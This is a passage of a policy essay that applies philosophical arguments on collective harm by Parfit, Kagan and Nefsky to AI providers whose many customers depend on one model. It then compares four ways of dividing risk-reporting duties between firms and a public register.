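The fairness argument assumes that a firm can be partly responsible for a harm that would have been just as bad without the firm. Philosophers have long disagreed about this assumption. *The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky, 2016) describes cases where many people's acts together have a large effect, although no single act seems to make a difference.

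In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued against ignoring tiny chances, tiny effects and the combined effects of many acts. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not deserve any thought. But suppose each important component of a nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically each day, and engineers ignored chances that small. With 1,000 of these components in each of 100 reactors, a catastrophe within ten days would be more likely than not. (The reactor numbers are invented, but the argument is Parfit's.) AI providers who each dismiss a one-in-a-million risk make the same mistake.

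Parfit's best-known example concerns effects too small to notice. Each of a thousand torturers used to have his own victim, and caused severe pain by turning a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit found it absurd to conclude that none of them acts wrongly.

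Parfit offered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each may add a real but unnoticeable amount of pain to a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal. Or each may act wrongly as a member of a group that together causes great suffering, even if no single member harms anyone. In 1984 Parfit preferred the second explanation, because people who doubt that pain can get unnoticeably worse could accept it too. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, considered the argument in relation to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly did slight, unnoticeable harm to many people besides those they killed or made ill.

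By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind about the group. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough to explain why the torturers act wrongly. If lightning had half-primed the machines, pressing the button would hurt the victims just as much as if other torturers had half-primed them. He still held that small effects on many people matter.

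Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties*, agrees that separate acts with measurable effects on particular people no longer explain all the ways people affect one another. Her list of everyday advice, from changing light bulbs to flying less, also shows how quickly demands multiply once every small contribution counts, which is a reason to keep each demand on a company small.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also looks only at single acts, but relies on chance. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. For 24 customers out of 25, buying a chicken changes nothing, but one customer's purchase triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands should therefore expect:

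1/25 chance × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

Correlated failure can have this structure. As more hospitals in a region adopt Model A, each purchase may be harmless until one does a lot of damage by leaving too few unaffected hospitals to help the others in an outage.

The calculation works only if the buyer doesn't know how close the threshold is. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the philosopher Budolfson's objection that supply chains contain buffers, and that a shopper might learn enough about them to be confident that the next order is far off. Kagan himself imagines a light above the counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. A register of which models hospitals use would give AI buyers similar information. If the region could cope with 20 groups on one model and only three used Model A, the next buyer would have little reason to worry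 about choosing it. If 20 already used it, the buyer would know that the choice mattered.

Some harms may have no single contribution that triggers them. Kagan argues that small contributions must cross a threshold somewhere, but Nefsky replied in 2011 that the argument doesn't establish this. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, even though removing all of them does. Human influence could be lost in the same way. In the benefits agency that shrank from 200 caseworkers to 40, no single retirement seems to have ended the staff's power to refuse an order.

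The dispute continues. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the approach based on expected harm. It argues that if no contribution triggers a large change, many contributions must each make a small one, and the expected harm is much the same. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky and calls Kagan's approach untenable. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* suggests that there may sometimes be no fact about whether a given total is harmful. Everyone in this debate accepts that the acts can do great harm together, so a regulator can limit the total without waiting for an answer or knowing which contribution made the difference.

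### What if a rival would sell the product anyway?

Suppose a provider considers withdrawing its hiring tool because too many employers depend on the same model. It has 100 customers, and 95 of them would switch to a rival's tool built on that model. On Kagan's approach, the provider should count the difference withdrawal makes, which is five fewer employers depending on the model, not 100. If all 100 would switch, withdrawal would not reduce the number at all.

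Parfit's 1984 view is stricter. In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, given what the other does, but both act wrongly because they harm him together. On this view, providers who together make a region dangerously dependent on one model could not excuse themselves by citing what the others did.

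In Parfit's 1988 draft, whether each person should hold back depends on what the others are likely to do. If there is the slightest chance that enough of them will hold back, and doing so requires no sacrifice, each should do it. If the others are certain to go ahead, a sacrifice is pointless. But Parfit also condemned agreeing in advance to do harm, because each person who agrees makes the others more likely to act. By the same reasoning, firms that jointly lobby against a limit on all of them can't excuse themselves by saying that none of them could have changed the outcome alone.

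*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends, in some cases, the excuse that one's own actions make no difference. It argues that if everyone else is determined to cause the harm, trying to cooperate with them is "delusional" and they are at fault. On this view, there is a real problem only when people cause harm together while each correctly follows the same moral theory. A careful provider among reckless ones can therefore use the excuse, but it fails if all providers are careful and each uses it about the others.

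According to Walsh, Nefsky later held that a contribution can be worth making without making a difference, as long as it isn't superfluous. Walsh is more skeptical and argues that individuals do nothing wrong in these cases, because the responsibility belongs to the collective. For AI products, the collective would presumably be the industry and its regulators.

| View | Should the provider withdraw if rivals would replace its product exactly? |
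|---|---|
| Parfit, 1984 | Yes, if the providers together do harm that they could together avoid |
| Parfit, 1988 | Only if enough rivals might hold back too, and the cost is low enough |
| Kagan | No, because the expected harm stays the same |
| Nefsky's later view | Only if withdrawing could still help to prevent the harm |
| Walsh | No, because the responsibility is collective |

These answers apply only to withdrawal. A provider should still report which model its tool runs on, because a rival that replaces the product can't add that missing information to the register.

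### Four ways to divide the work

Lawmakers could leave assessments as they are, which would cost firms nothing but rely on them to volunteer information. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Of the largest 100, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. Companies that disclose more get little credit and may attract criticism, so disclosure is unlikely to improve by itself.

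Adding a catastrophic-risk question to every form would be simple to legislate, but the answers might not be useful. The nearest test is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that began in February 2025. In the first round, 24 organizations submitted reports, which reviewers found high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. Those organizations had volunteered, so firms that answer only because they must might do worse. A second version, from May 2026, has more structured questions and covers systemic risks, but an organization can still complete it without naming any risk it faces. American agencies were legally required to review cumulative environmental effects, and those reviews were often thin too.

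A third possibility is to require a full analysis only when a product affects very many people or acts without human approval. An agent that can move a company's money on its own, for example, deserves far more scrutiny than a travel app. Hacker and colleagues dislike the AI Act's threshold, but they see good reasons for having one, since a threshold spares small firms, gives everyone a clear rule and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of risk.

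Choosing the threshold is hard. Because the AI Act refers to the "most advanced" models, a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear, even if its uses and risks stay the same. Older models can also do serious harm. Hacker and colleagues give the example of fake nude images, which people can make with image models well behind the frontier.

A threshold based on the size of each deployment would miss cases where many deployments depend on the same model. If the threshold were 100,000 people a week, a hospital group with 9,000 patients a week would be far below it. So would each of the 28 groups that use Model A, although 28 groups of that size would serve 252,000 patients a week in total. A firm could avoid a threshold based on autonomy by paying an employee to approve every decision unread, then truthfully reporting that a person approves them all.

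In the fourth arrangement, firms report facts and a public body combines them. The EU's register of financial firms' technology contracts works this way and has helped the authorities identify critical suppliers. Recording facts is also legally safer for firms than recording judgments. A hospital that records "Model A, 9,000 patients a week" creates less evidence against itself than one that weighs possible deaths against the cost of safeguards. Publishing the numbers may also change firms' behavior, as emissions reporting did among British companies, although emissions are easier to measure and compare.

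Firms could still report a backup they have never tested, or leave out a subcontractor's model. The public body could catch some of this by comparing reports from buyers, software firms and developers, which should match. A more basic weakness is that the body couldn't add up slow losses of human influence, because they have no common unit.

Collecting the reports and adding them up would also require staff. Stein and colleagues, who studied audits in other high-risk industries, estimated in 2024 that auditing advanced AI models could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US. Adding up reports should take fewer, but nobody has tried it for AI across a whole economy.

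Some of the reports would have to be confidential, and Saeri and colleagues note that most large companies have no confidential channel for reporting AI risks. They add that confidential reports shouldn't replace public ones, which outsiders need in order to compare companies.

| Arrangement | Information gained | Cost | Room for evasion | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave assessments as they are | Whatever firms volunteer | Nothing extra | No duty to evade | Mostly over one product or model at a time |
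| A catastrophe question on every form | Many vague answers that nobody can add | High in total and hardest on small firms | Large, because a vague answer is enough | No new power |
| Full analysis above a threshold | Detailed, but about few products | High for each product, moderate in total | Firms can stay below the line or add a nominal human check | Over the products above the line |
| Firms report facts, a public body adds them | Totals for shared dependence, little about slow loss of influence | Low for each firm, plus public staff | Smaller, because reports can be compared | None unless a law grants it |

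The fourth arrangement gives the most useful information for the effort, at least about correlated failure. Its totals could also be used to set a threshold for requiring a full analysis. For example, if more than half of a region's bookings depended on one model, the developer and the largest users might have to show how the region would cope without it. The threshold would apply to buyers' combined share, so many small buyers using the same model could still reach it.

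Saeri and colleagues suggest another way to limit the burden. All large companies would report on a short common list of risks, and some would add others based on their industry or their role in AI. A bank would add fraud, for instance, and companies that deploy AI would add the risks of interacting agents.

Information alone doesn't reduce the risk much. A public body could publish each model's share without new powers, and some buyers would then choose a less common model, but others would still prefer the best one. To change their decision, the public body would need authority to require tested backups, or to stop public hospitals from buying more of a model that already dominates the region.

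Using those powers would harm some people and benefit others. If a hospital has to use a less accurate assistant to prevent an outage that may never happen, some of its patients will be worse off. A software firm has neither the information nor the right to make that choice for a whole region. A public authority could at least explain its decision to the patients it harms and those it protects, and answer to them if it chose badly.
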